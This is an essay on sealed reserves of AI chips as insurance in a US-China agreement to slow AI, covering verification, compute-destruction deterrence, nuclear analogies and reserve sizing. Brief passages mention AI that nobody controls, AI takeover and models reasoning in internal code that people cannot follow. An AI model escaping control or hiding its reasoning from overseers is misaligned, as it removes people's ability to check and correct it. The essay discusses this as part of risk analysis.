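# Sealed reserves of AI chips as insurance in an arms-control agreement

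## What a sealed reserve of AI chips is and who has proposed one

A sealed reserve of AI chips is a declared stock of processors that a state keeps switched off, under seal and inspection, so that it has computing power to fall back on if an agreement limiting AI collapses. No state holds one, and few people have written about the idea. The clearest proposal is the "cold storage" in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a deal under which the United States, China and eventually most other countries delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until 2040. Cold storage is one of the scenario's provisions in case the deal fails.

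### Why an agreement would count chips

An agreement to limit AI needs something that inspectors can find and measure. Hardware is easier to monitor than software, because a researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states might check what AI developers are doing, ranks computing power among the most promising things to monitor. The first reason it gives is that the most advanced systems need it. Governments could track where the hardware goes or require changes to its design.

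The most important hardware is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Accelerators vary a good deal in speed, so the number of chips a country has is a poor measure of what it can do with them. Analysts instead use the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A chip that does the relevant arithmetic twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* defines the unit similarly, but adds that raw processing performance is most directly relevant to training models and is a strong proxy for running them.

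In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimate draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports, and it covers chips delivered, whether or not they still work. The AI Futures Project forecast that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. At that rate, it would reach a little over 30 million by December 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

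This much hardware is hard to hide while it is running. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, so a site with 100,000 of them would draw about 70 megawatts and give off as much heat. Chips in a sealed reserve draw no power, so inspectors lose the most convenient outward sign of a data centre and have to go inside to verify the reserve.

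The chips would also be easier to track because few firms make them. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, points out that only a handful of companies can design accelerators (such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China) and only a few factories can produce them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors at those factories could track new chips from the day of manufacture. Chips already sold are harder to trace, but customer records would lead to most of them. The essay cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of the existing stock, though nobody has attempted such a search, so the estimate is untested. The remaining 1.5% would still be a lot of hardware, about 225,000 H100-equivalents based on Epoch AI's January figure.

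### Running, sealed and hidden chips

Under such an agreement, a party's running stock is the declared chips operating in monitored data centres. Its sealed reserve is also declared, but switched off. Any undeclared chips the party holds are a covert stockpile, whether officials hid them before the deal or smugglers brought them in afterwards.

A hypothetical state has a million H100-equivalents, of which 900,000 are running, 90,000 are sealed and 10,000 are hidden. While the agreement holds, the hidden chips are 1% of the total and seem a minor problem. If a rival then destroys all the running chips, 100,000 remain, of which 90% are in the sealed reserve and 10% are hidden. A reserve that seems marginal in peacetime could determine which state is ahead after an attack.

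An agreement can fail through breakout or exit. Breakout is a rush by one party, open or secret, to build forbidden AI before the others can respond. Exit is the end of a party's obligations, either because it withdraws lawfully or openly abandons them. A government can exit without attempting breakout, and one that is breaking out in secret has good reason to remain a member in good standing.

Many nuclear arms-control agreements have broken down or lapsed. Astral Codex Ten cites the START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow and the nuclear deal with Iran. The START treaties held for decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it lapsed in 2026. The Iran deal barely lasted two years. Plan A's own team puts the chance that an international slowdown of AI breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years at about one half. That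 is a judgment, not a measured rate, but people who hold it have good reason to plan for the end of a deal while drafting it.

### Plan A's design

In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Research methods become public. The parties then keep building data centres in very large numbers, under a shared limit on how capable the AI inside them may be.

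The plan's designers want more chips from a slowdown for two reasons. First, spare hardware lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as very large models that reason in text people can read. A more efficient model might reason in an internal code that nobody can follow. Second, hardware is easier to guard than ideas. If capability grows through better algorithms, those algorithms will leak to secret projects, whereas a building full of chips stays in place.

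Because of this choice, a deal that collapses after several years of building could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed it. Tom Davidson, a critic who is broadly sympathetic to the plan, works through the numbers in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. The process would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described the same worry less precisely in 80,000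 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He said that countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month from it in 2033.

The plan's solution is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the AI chips the other is running if the agreement fails. The name plays on mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Kokotajlo described two ways to set it up and would use both.

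One technical approach is to design new chips that work only while they keep receiving a coded message from the rival country. American chips would need a regular "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Shutting down chips this way would hurt nobody, but a government might worry that the other side has found a way to keep its chips running without the messages.

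The other way is to rely on geography, which is cruder but harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada, where neither country could defend them. If the deal broke down and Chinese forces moved on the American sites, Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before they were captured, and that the same would happen at the Chinese sites in Canada. The chips would then be destroyed without missile strikes on places such as northern Virginia. He would accept other host countries that wanted the jobs and the influence. The plan also confines chip factories and automated industry to zones within easy reach of the rival because, as Forethought explains, a country that kept them could soon rebuild what it had lost.

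*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a forerunner of the idea, a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening sabotage. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls mutually assured compute destruction a version of MAIM. MAIM assumes that rivals can already sabotage each other, while under Plan A the parties would deliberately build their data centres to be vulnerable. Whether a government would carry out the destruction, at enormous cost to its own economy, is disputed, and Davidson doubts it.

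Cold storage gives each party a reserve of chips that is outside the threat of destruction and that it can return to if the deal fails. If the destruction left both countries with nothing, the outcome would depend on who could rebuild first or who had hidden the most chips. A government that foresaw this would be unlikely to sign. The designers want the total reserve to be well below the stock of chips in use, so that a renewed race would start from a less frightening level. They would divide it roughly as the world's computing power was divided before the deal, which Forethought gives as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. The parties would then regain their old relative position, without most of the hardware they have built since.

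Besides ordinary accelerators, the designers suggest that the reserve could hold things both sides would want to survive a breakdown of the agreement. These include the stored parameters of models that developers made safer but somewhat less efficient, and large quantities of specialised chips with such a model permanently built into the circuits, so that they can run only that model. After a breakdown, a country could use these chips to keep its hospitals and offices supplied with AI, but they would do little to help it train a new model.

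### Chips switched off for safety

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would also leave chips idle, but for a different purpose. They want to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. They accept that their agreement would reduce the United States' lead, expose some sensitive information to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets.

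Article V of the draft requires parties to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. This threshold is low, since sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers and amount to about a millionth of the stock that Epoch AI estimated. The same article forbids parties to destroy chips without supervision, probably because a state could otherwise report ten thousand chips destroyed and hide them instead. Under Article VII, owners must power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors check that they are off.

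Under Article VII, chips are therefore left idle because inspectors can't verify what they are being used for, and they could be used again once inspectors had a way to do so. In Plan A, the owner keeps chips idle to have a reserve if the deal ends, even though inspectors may be able to monitor their use.

An inspector might not be able to tell a sealed reserve from chips that were shut down because they were hard to verify. If the MIRI agreement collapsed while many chips were off under Article VII, at sites on their owners' own soil, those chips would immediately become a reserve. Its size and its division between the parties would depend on which chips had happened to be hard to verify, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice. Even negotiators with no interest in insurance would therefore have reason to ask what each side could switch back on.

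### How far the diplomacy has got

By December 2026 the United States and China had a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, both begun that September, but no agreement to limit or even count AI chips. A government can use an incident channel without disclosing what it owns, but a sealed reserve would require it to declare all its chips and let foreign inspectors check the declaration.

*AI 2040* recommends a deal that the AI Futures Project does not claim is likely, and it is written as a story to test whether the parts of the plan work together. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his and his coauthors' estimates of the chance that governments will carry out Plan A or something like it range from about 5% to 20%. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that waiting favors them, which gives them little reason to bargain yet, and that American leaders may see no need for a deal while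 they are ahead. He thinks either view could change if the risks became harder to ignore or if China concluded that it would not catch up.

Smuggling makes a deal harder to reach even if both governments want one. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but traders have smuggled them in anyway, so the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. If so, it could not declare them even if it wanted to, and American officials would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them. He argued that, for a deal, it is more important for the Chinese government to know where China's chips are than for the American government to know.

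## Whether a reserve would deter a party from breaking out

A government that limits its own AI under a treaty has to plan for a rival that cheats. Astral Codex Ten argues that any deal between the United States and China should leave each side better off even if it expects the other to try as hard as it can to defect. Meeting that demanding standard would depend mostly on inspectors. Sealed reserves might help by making breakout less rewarding, though they could also make it safer for the country that attempts it.

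### The case for deterrence

A country gains from breaking out if it can get so far ahead that nobody catches up. Suppose one party secretly diverts part of its running stock to forbidden research, and the others find out three weeks later. The others may lose their own running stock in the mutual destruction that follows. Without a reserve, they would have to build new data centres, and probably new chip factories, while the cheat worked with whatever hardware it had managed to protect. With a reserve, they could break the seals and start their own programme. The cheat would keep its head start, but it would be competing with countries that had working chips. Because each party declares its reserve, the cheat's leaders would know this before they began.

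A reserve also matters when a government only suspects a breakout, for example because inspectors have found an unexplained rise in power use at a rival's data centre. If a successful breakout would leave that government with nothing, it has reason to act on thin evidence, either by attacking or by starting its own breakout. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Davidson describes how a country that fears a rival's secret project is tempted to go first to avoid being crushed. A country with a reserve can wait for another inspection, since a wrong guess would weaken it but not defeat it. This may be the more useful effect, because honest parties will sometimes look guilty and an agreement that is supposed to last a decade has to survive many false alarms.

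Reserves would reassure honest parties, but they would also soften the punishment for cheating. If a party's breakout failed and its rivals destroyed its data centres, it could fall back on its own sealed chips. Insurers call this moral hazard, as when a homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to be careful with matches. Negotiators have no way of giving reserves only to honest parties.

### An illustrative calculation

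An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two effects combine. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 100 to a country, staying in the agreement is worth 20, and a failed breakout is worth −50. If nobody has a reserve, the country succeeds with probability 0.6. The attempt is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, which is more than 20, so the country does better by breaking out.

Next, suppose that the country's rivals have reserves, and that these cut its chance of success to 0.3. The attempt is now worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so the country does better by staying in the agreement. But if it also has a reserve of its own, it might lose only 10 if it fails. The attempt is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23, which makes breaking out slightly better than staying in again.

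| Who has a reserve | Chance of success | Cost of failure | Value of breaking out | Value of staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Only the rivals | 0.3 | 50 | −5 | 20 |
| Everyone | 0.3 | 10 | 23 | 20 |
| Only the cheat | 0.6 | 10 | 56 | 20 |

Breaking out is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than (S + L) / (W + L), where W is the value of winning, S the value of staying in and L the loss from failure. The country needs a chance of at least 47% if L is 50, but only 27% if L is 10. Rivals' reserves lower a cheat's chance of success, while its own reserve lowers the chance it needs by reducing L, so deterrence depends on which falls further. The margin is thin in this case, and the country would stay in if S were 25, or if L were 15 instead of 10. A rule that a proven cheat forfeits its reserve would bring L back up towards 50, provided that somebody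 could enforce it.

The fall in the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3 depends on how often inspectors discover a breakout in time. One way to get both figures is to assume that they discover three in four. Breakouts they miss succeed 90% of the time, whether or not the rivals have reserves. Those they discover succeed 50% of the time if the rivals have no reserves and 10% if they do. If inspectors discovered only half of all breakouts in time, the chance of success against reserves would be 0.5. The attempt would then be worth 25 even to a country with no reserve of its own, so the rivals' reserves would no longer be enough to deter it.

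This analysis treats a government as a single, careful decision-maker that knows the odds and faces only two outcomes. It leaves out allies, domestic politics and the chance to try again later. It also fixes the value of staying in the agreement at 20, although a country that expected its rival to break out would value staying much less.

The most important omission is probably the danger of the AI itself. Suppose leaders believed that one successful breakout in three would end with an AI that nobody controlled, and they counted that outcome as −100. Success would then be worth about 33 on average. Even with no reserves, the attempt would be worth 0.6 × 33 − 0.4 × 50, or roughly zero, so they would stay in the agreement. Leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore matter more than the reserves.

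### Virtual nuclear arsenals and the race to rebuild

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about whether the ability to rebuild a weapon can deter as well as the weapon does. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that countries give up their nuclear weapons but keep the knowledge of how to make them. A letter defending the book in The New York Review of Books set out the central argument that nuclear weapons could still deter without existing, because that knowledge would remain. A country that secretly rearmed would have to expect its victims to do the same.

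The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes Schell's plan as a freeze on arsenals, then an agreement to abolish them, and finally strategic defences. Defences make more sense in a disarmed world than in one with thousands of missiles, since they would only have to stop the few weapons that a cheating country could build before others responded.

Reviewers criticized Schell's *The Abolition* on opposite grounds. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, reviewed it with some scorn in *The New York Review of Books*. He quoted Schell's claim that countries would keep the agreement because each knew that "a breakdown of the agreement would be to no one's advantage", and concluded that Schell was merely telling the superpowers to agree to agree. McFarlane (1984) objected that the plan still relied on deterrence and followed military planners'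 existing thinking.

Zuckerman's complaint is also a fair one about sealed reserves. A breakdown that would be bad for everyone on average can still look good to one government on a particular day, as the example with a 60% chance of success shows. Schell later returned to this difficulty in *The Power of Abolition*, where he asked whether only countries living in harmony could give up nuclear weapons, or whether an agreement could be robust enough to include rivals and even enemies.

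In the mid-1990s, the American security analyst Michael Mazarr developed a more practical version, known as virtual nuclear arsenals. Countries would take their weapons apart and store the components separately under monitoring. No country would have a weapon ready to use, but each could reassemble some if the arrangement failed. This is closer to a sealed reserve than Schell's plan is, because the hardware still exists and inspectors can count it.

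The best-known objection to any such scheme came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for work on conflict and cooperation. In a 2009 essay, he argued that a world without nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than the present one. In a passage reproduced by First Things (2009), he described the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice. They would hold drills, stay on high alert, and choose targets in advance so they could destroy one another's nuclear facilities. Any war could become a nuclear war, because "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt."

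Schelling also thought it was misleading to ask whether a country has nuclear weapons. Switzerland, for example, could be said to have no army today and yet have one tomorrow. For a nuclear power that had disarmed, Schelling wanted to see a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when. The most useful description of a sealed reserve would be a similar schedule of how many chips could be running and by when. A million chips that could be running in a week would be a very different reserve from a million that needed six months.

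In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) identified the assumption behind Schelling's argument. Besides doubting that anyone could verify abolition, Schelling assumed that nuclear weapons are so powerful that governments in a major crisis would find them irresistible. That assumption is open to dispute for nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, but it is harder to dismiss for superintelligence. Most people who want an agreement on AI want one because they expect superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power, if the owner can control it. They should therefore take Schelling's race to rebuild seriously.

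There is a partial answer to this. Schelling was describing a race that starts from nothing, in which the first few weapons are decisive because nobody else has any. If both sides held large declared reserves, the first few chips to be restarted would matter much less. But each side would still have an incentive to destroy the other's reserve before it could be switched on.

### How AI chips differ from warheads

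Nuclear weapons deter through the threat of retaliation, and a country can retaliate without matching its enemy's numbers. A country that can rebuild and deliver twenty warheads can do terrible damage to one with two hundred, so it might be quite safe. A sealed reserve carries no such threat by itself. It helps a victim only if the victim can use it to develop AI that offsets the cheat's, which depends on how many chips each side has and how far behind the victim starts. A victim with a tenth of the cheat's working chips might only lose more slowly.

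A chip store would also be a more tempting target. Inspectors have to know where it is, so the rival would know too. An attack on a remote warehouse might kill very few people, so a government that would never risk a first strike on nuclear forces might consider attacking a chip store. Schelling's fear of prepared strikes on rebuilding facilities therefore applies at least as strongly to AI chips.

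The two kinds of breakout would also begin differently. In Schell's disarmed world, nobody has a working bomb, so a cheat has to make one. Under Plan A, millions of AI chips would be running every day, and a cheat could start with those and leave its seals intact. Broken seals might then be the last sign of a breakout, and inspectors who watched the reserve closely but the running chips poorly could miss the earlier signs.

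Schell's assumption about knowledge, at least, largely holds under Plan A. The plan makes AI research public, so a country that restarted its reserve would already know most of the methods the cheat was using. But the openness also helps the cheat. Forethought explains that companies under the plan can keep researching new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Anyone could therefore read a growing collection of banned techniques, and a country that broke out could use them all almost immediately.

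### Forethought's "dry tinder" criticism

Davidson compares Plan A to people who stop a fire at the gates of their city and then fill the city with dry tinder while they study the fire. The tinder stands mostly for computing power, which would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster by 2033 and 600 times faster by 2040.

These figures matter for deterrence because a reserve needs time to work. Suppose again that the others discover a breakout after three weeks. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, as it might in 2030, they have lost about 6% of the time available and can still respond. In 2033 the same explosion would take about two weeks, so it would be over before they knew it had begun. Even a very large reserve could then help only by deterring the cheat beforehand.

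The 600-fold figure is probably too high as a forecast. One reader of Forethought's essay objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to give a result, more chips will not produce it sooner, and squeezing a year of progress into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay. This is a good objection to the extreme case, but it does less to help a plan that depends on catching a cheat within days, because even a 25-fold speed-up would be too fast for most governments.

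Davidson also worries that as hardware and published methods spread through the 2030s, more companies and countries would be able to start a fast intelligence explosion, so there would be more parties to deter.

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to keep stockpiled chips from fuelling a new race, but Davidson doubts that it would work quickly enough. A cheat could copy its trained models and research out of its data centres shortly before the other side destroyed them, and so start the next race ahead. It could also secretly disable the mechanisms that let a rival switch off its chips, or fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces out of the region where its data centres stand. A third power would make deterrence harder. If Europe caught up and built some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China,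 neither country could destroy all of them alone, so each would depend on its rival for part of its security.

Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to destroy anything. The United States does not launch a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same reasoning, a country that catches its rival cheating will spare the rival's data centres to protect its own, whereas Plan A needs it to destroy them. The losses would be certain and immediate, and would extend to chip factories and automated industry. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the physical economy.

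Reserves could make China less likely to carry out a threat to retaliate if the United States broke out. On Plan A's figures for 2040, China would have 20% of the world's running computing power and the United States 35%, or a little over half as much for China. The reserves follow the older division, in which China has a tenth as much as the United States. If China responded to a breakout by destroying everything in reach, it would fall from the first of these positions to the second. Forethought concludes that this would probably harm China's chance of winning the race that followed. American leaders could work this out too, and might doubt that China would act.

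A reserve could still make the threat of mutual destruction more believable in a different way. A country without one would have no AI chips left afterward, and its leaders might do almost anything to avoid that. A country with a reserve could keep some essential services running. This benefit is hard to weigh against the loss of factories and robots, but it seems unlikely to outweigh that loss.

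As one remedy, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would lose much of a reserve's value, because a government could no longer use its reserve to buy time to check whether an alarm was false.

How much the extra hardware matters also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster changes little. If no explosion would otherwise happen and the risk of extinction is 10%, the extra hardware could make a failed deal much worse than no deal. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, partly because governments could add chips later and would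 find it very hard to give them up.

### The designers' answers and their odds

Davidson raised the tinder problem while Plan A was still a draft, and the plan's designers agree that it is serious. They count Davidson among their constructive critics in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

The proposal relies heavily on geography to ensure that the chips are destroyed. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, one side might keep its own, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. If they were on the rival's border, the owner would destroy its own chips to keep them from an invader, which is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody would choose destruction. But the rival would still have to start the invasion, knowing that its own data centres were equally exposed, and Davidson's question about whether it would do so remains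 open.

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), written the day after the scenario came out, proposed working out a variant that holds AI back mainly by limiting computing power instead of algorithms. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, thought this variant would answer Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. A sealed reserve would then be a larger share of all chips, so opening it would have a larger effect.

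The Plan A team's estimates of how the deal might fail show where a reserve would be most useful. The team puts the chance of a breakdown or serious decline within ten years at about 50%, or nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant. One author gives a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. A member of the team, commenting on thezvi's post about the plan, gave a lower figure of about 10% for the narrower event that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Such a project would have roughly a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, even if a government had prepared well for it.

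Larsen says the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains quite uncertain. Still, the order is plausible, and it favours reserves. In an open breakdown, everyone knows the deal has ended, and each side can break its seals. If a secret project has already overtaken the other parties, they may learn of it too late to use their reserves.

The 50% also includes failures that no reserve could deter, because they don't begin with a party deciding that a breakout is worth the risk. An agreement can decline because a new president dislikes it, the public loses interest, or the parties stop agreeing about what it requires. A reserve might limit the damage afterwards, but deterrence applies to only part of the risk, and nobody has estimated how large that part is.

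### Destroying surplus chips instead

An alternative to a reserve is to destroy the chips it would hold. A cheat would then have no sealed stock to use, and anyone who wanted to restart the race would have to make new chips. The commentary on MIRI's treaty draft accepts that, if algorithms do not improve, destroying chips would make a breakout take longer, because making AI chips is slow and hard to conceal. But it does not find the extra time clearly worth giving up all AI chips, since it takes the view that inspectors could track them and verify how their owners use them.

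That argument is about chips in use, which the draft lets countries keep partly so that the world can go on benefiting from existing AI services. Sealed chips provide no services, so negotiators would prefer sealing surplus chips to destroying them only if they believed that the insurance and deterrent effect were worthwhile in themselves, or that they would later find a safe use for the hardware.

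A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed going much further. The United States, its allies and China would destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories that make them, the lithography machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the expert teams. The reader guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, even if everyone started at full speed on the day the deal failed. Diplomats could use those years to revive the deal. The guess seems reasonable for a thorough demolition, though automated industry could speed up the rebuilding.

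A member of the Plan A team replied that this might be as good as their own plan or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 of them might gain a large advantage in a world without data centres, but would gain little in a world full of them. The reader was less worried, believing that most chips in constant use fail after about five years and that the project could not easily buy more. The reader also put the chance that spies would discover such a project above 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it.

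The two sides differed most over whether governments would try to cheat at all. The reader thought that countries frightened enough to destroy their own chip industry would be too frightened to build forbidden AI in secret. Another participant replied that each country would still gain power by going somewhat beyond whatever limit was best for everyone, so more fear would lead countries to agree on a lower limit and then exceed it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they don't benefit from it.

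If the second participant is right, destroying chips does not remove the need for deterrence. Sealing them instead would let an honest country that finds a covert project respond in weeks or months with chips it already owns, rather than wait a decade for new factories. But a dishonest country would also have its reserve available on the day it decides to leave the agreement. The parties could agree to destroy a sealed reserve later, although Davidson's point about the difficulty of giving up valuable hardware suggests that they rarely would.

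## How large the reserve should be and how to divide it

Negotiators who decide to seal surplus chips have to agree on how many to seal and who owns them. If they seal too few, the party with the largest covert stockpile will dominate if the agreement collapses, but a party with too large a reserve can use it for a breakout. Plan A proposes a reserve well below the running stock, which leaves a very wide range that some invented numbers can help narrow.

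### Ten million sealed chips and half a million hidden ones

Suppose the parties seal 10 million H100-equivalents and divide them as Plan A divides its cold storage, with 8 million (80%) for the United States, 800,000 (8%) for China and 1.2 million (12%) for everyone else. The agreement then collapses, and the two sides destroy every running chip. If nobody has cheated, China is left with a tenth as many chips as the United States.

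If China had a covert stockpile of 500,000 H100-equivalents, about what a secret Chinese project has in one branch of *AI 2040*, it could fill about six data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts that site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The stockpile would also take most of a year's production from Huawei. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives the company's output as 750,000 of its newest chips in a year, or roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents if they are about as fast as the chips at Horinger.

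With the hidden chips, China has 1.3 million chips to the United States' 8 million, and the ratio moves from 1:10 to about 1:6. If the total reserve were 1 million, China would have 580,000 and the United States 800,000, a ratio of about 1:1.4. With no reserve, China would have a monopoly.

A short formula gives the size that a party needs. Let R be the total reserve, a the honest party's share of it, b the cheat's share, C the cheat's covert stockpile and k the lead that the honest party wants to keep. The honest party has aR chips after the collapse and the cheat has bR + C. The honest party keeps its lead if aR ≥ k(bR + C), which rearranges to:

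R ≥ kC / (a − kb)

If China has 500,000 hidden chips, the reserve must hold at least 5 × 0.5 / (0.8 − 0.4), or 6.25 million, chips for the United States to have five times as many as China. The United States would then have 5 million chips and China 1 million, including the hidden 500,000.

Five is an arbitrary choice, but it can be roughly converted into time. Larsen gives the Plan A team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If smaller differences follow the same pattern, a project with five times as many chips moves about 3.5 times as fast. If the cheat needed a year to reach superintelligence, the United States would need about three and a half months, so it could start eight months late and still finish first. With a lead of only 1.4 to 1, it would have to start within three months.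 Both figures assume that both sides start with equally good models and methods.

The required reserve rises in proportion to the covert stockpile. If China had hidden 1.5 million chips, the United States would need a reserve of 18.75 million to stay five times ahead. Larger leads soon become impractical. Against 500,000 hidden chips, an eightfold lead takes a reserve of 25 million and a ninefold lead takes 56 million. A tenfold lead is impossible at any size, because the two countries' shares of the reserve are ten to one and any hidden chip would bring the lead below that.

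Hidden chips help the United States less than China, because the United States already has most of the reserve. If the United States had the 500,000 hidden chips and China had none, a 10-million reserve would give it 8.5 million chips to China's 800,000, a ratio of 10.6 to 1. With a 1-million reserve, the ratio would be 16 to 1, and China's entire sealed stock would equal about one Horinger.

| Total reserve | US lead if China hides 0.5 million | US lead if the US hides 0.5 million |
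|---|---|---|
| None | None (Chinese monopoly) | US monopoly |
| 1 million | 1.4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 6.25 million | 5 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 10 million | 6.2 to 1 | 10.6 to 1 |
| 100 million | 9.4 to 1 | 10.1 to 1 |

If the United States cheats, a reserve therefore saves China from an American monopoly, but with these shares, a reserve of any size would still leave the United States with at least a ten-to-one advantage. Chinese negotiators would care more about their share of the reserve than about its total size.

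### When a reserve is too large

The American part of a 10-million-chip reserve would equal more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock in January 2026. Whether the American part is dangerous depends on how many chips are running. It would be a minor addition to the enormous running stock in Plan A, but a major one under what Larsen calls GPU arms control, a rival plan in which countries limit their stock of chips or the number they add, much as earlier treaties limited weapons.

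Suppose such a treaty caps the running stock at 15 million chips, and the parties hold it in the proportions Plan A expects for 2040: 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for the rest. The United States would then be running 5.25 million chips and China 3 million. If the United States opened its reserve, it would have 13.25 million, two and a half times as many, and its lead over China would grow from 1.75:1 to 4.4:1. By Larsen's estimate, its research would go about twice as fast. China would have only 800,000 sealed chips to add in response.

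If the reserve were cut to 2 million chips, the United States would gain less by opening it, about 30%. But if the agreement collapsed and China had hidden half a million chips, the United States would be only 2.4 times ahead. Better inspection eases this trade-off, because if the largest stockpile a party could plausibly hide is halved, the others need only half the reserve.

### Pre-agreement shares

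The argument for dividing the reserve by pre-agreement shares is that no government wants to end up worse off than if it had never signed. But countries' shares of the world's chips change while the agreement lasts. If the deal collapsed in 2040 and both sides destroyed their running stock, China's chip stock relative to the United States' would drop from 1:1.75 to 1:10. The rest of the world would do worse still, with its share of working chips falling from 45% to 12%.

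Chinese leaders might refuse those terms because they may expect China's share to grow beyond 8%. That figure reflects years in which American export controls kept the best chips out of China. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft programme that would use 80% domestic chips and finish in 2028, although limited chip production in China could delay it. A government planning to spend $295 billion would be reluctant to accept a permanent share based on what it owned beforehand.

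Chinese leaders may also doubt that they are losing. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, a blogger puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. The blogger also lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more. By the same reasoning, the more China expects to gain ground, the longer it will want to wait before fixing the shares of the reserve.

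Waiting could also go badly for China. Perry World House estimates that Huawei produces less than 1% as much computing capacity as its American competitors. That looks too low, since it implies American output of more than 54 million H100-equivalents a year, over three times the world's total stock in January 2026. But even if the true figure were 3% or 4%, China's share would still be shrinking, and 8% might later seem generous.

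American negotiators would have their own reasons to insist on the old shares. In the Forethought critique, Davidson notes that under Plan A China nearly catches up on computing power and fully catches up on algorithms. Destroying the running stock would restore only the hardware gap. China would keep the algorithms and, most likely, the latest chip technology, and it has more industry to rebuild with. Davidson thinks China could well end up dominant, and fears that this would lead to a single global dictator. Davidson still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship, but would like a version that does more to preserve the present balance. Giving the United States 80% of the reserve is one way to do that.

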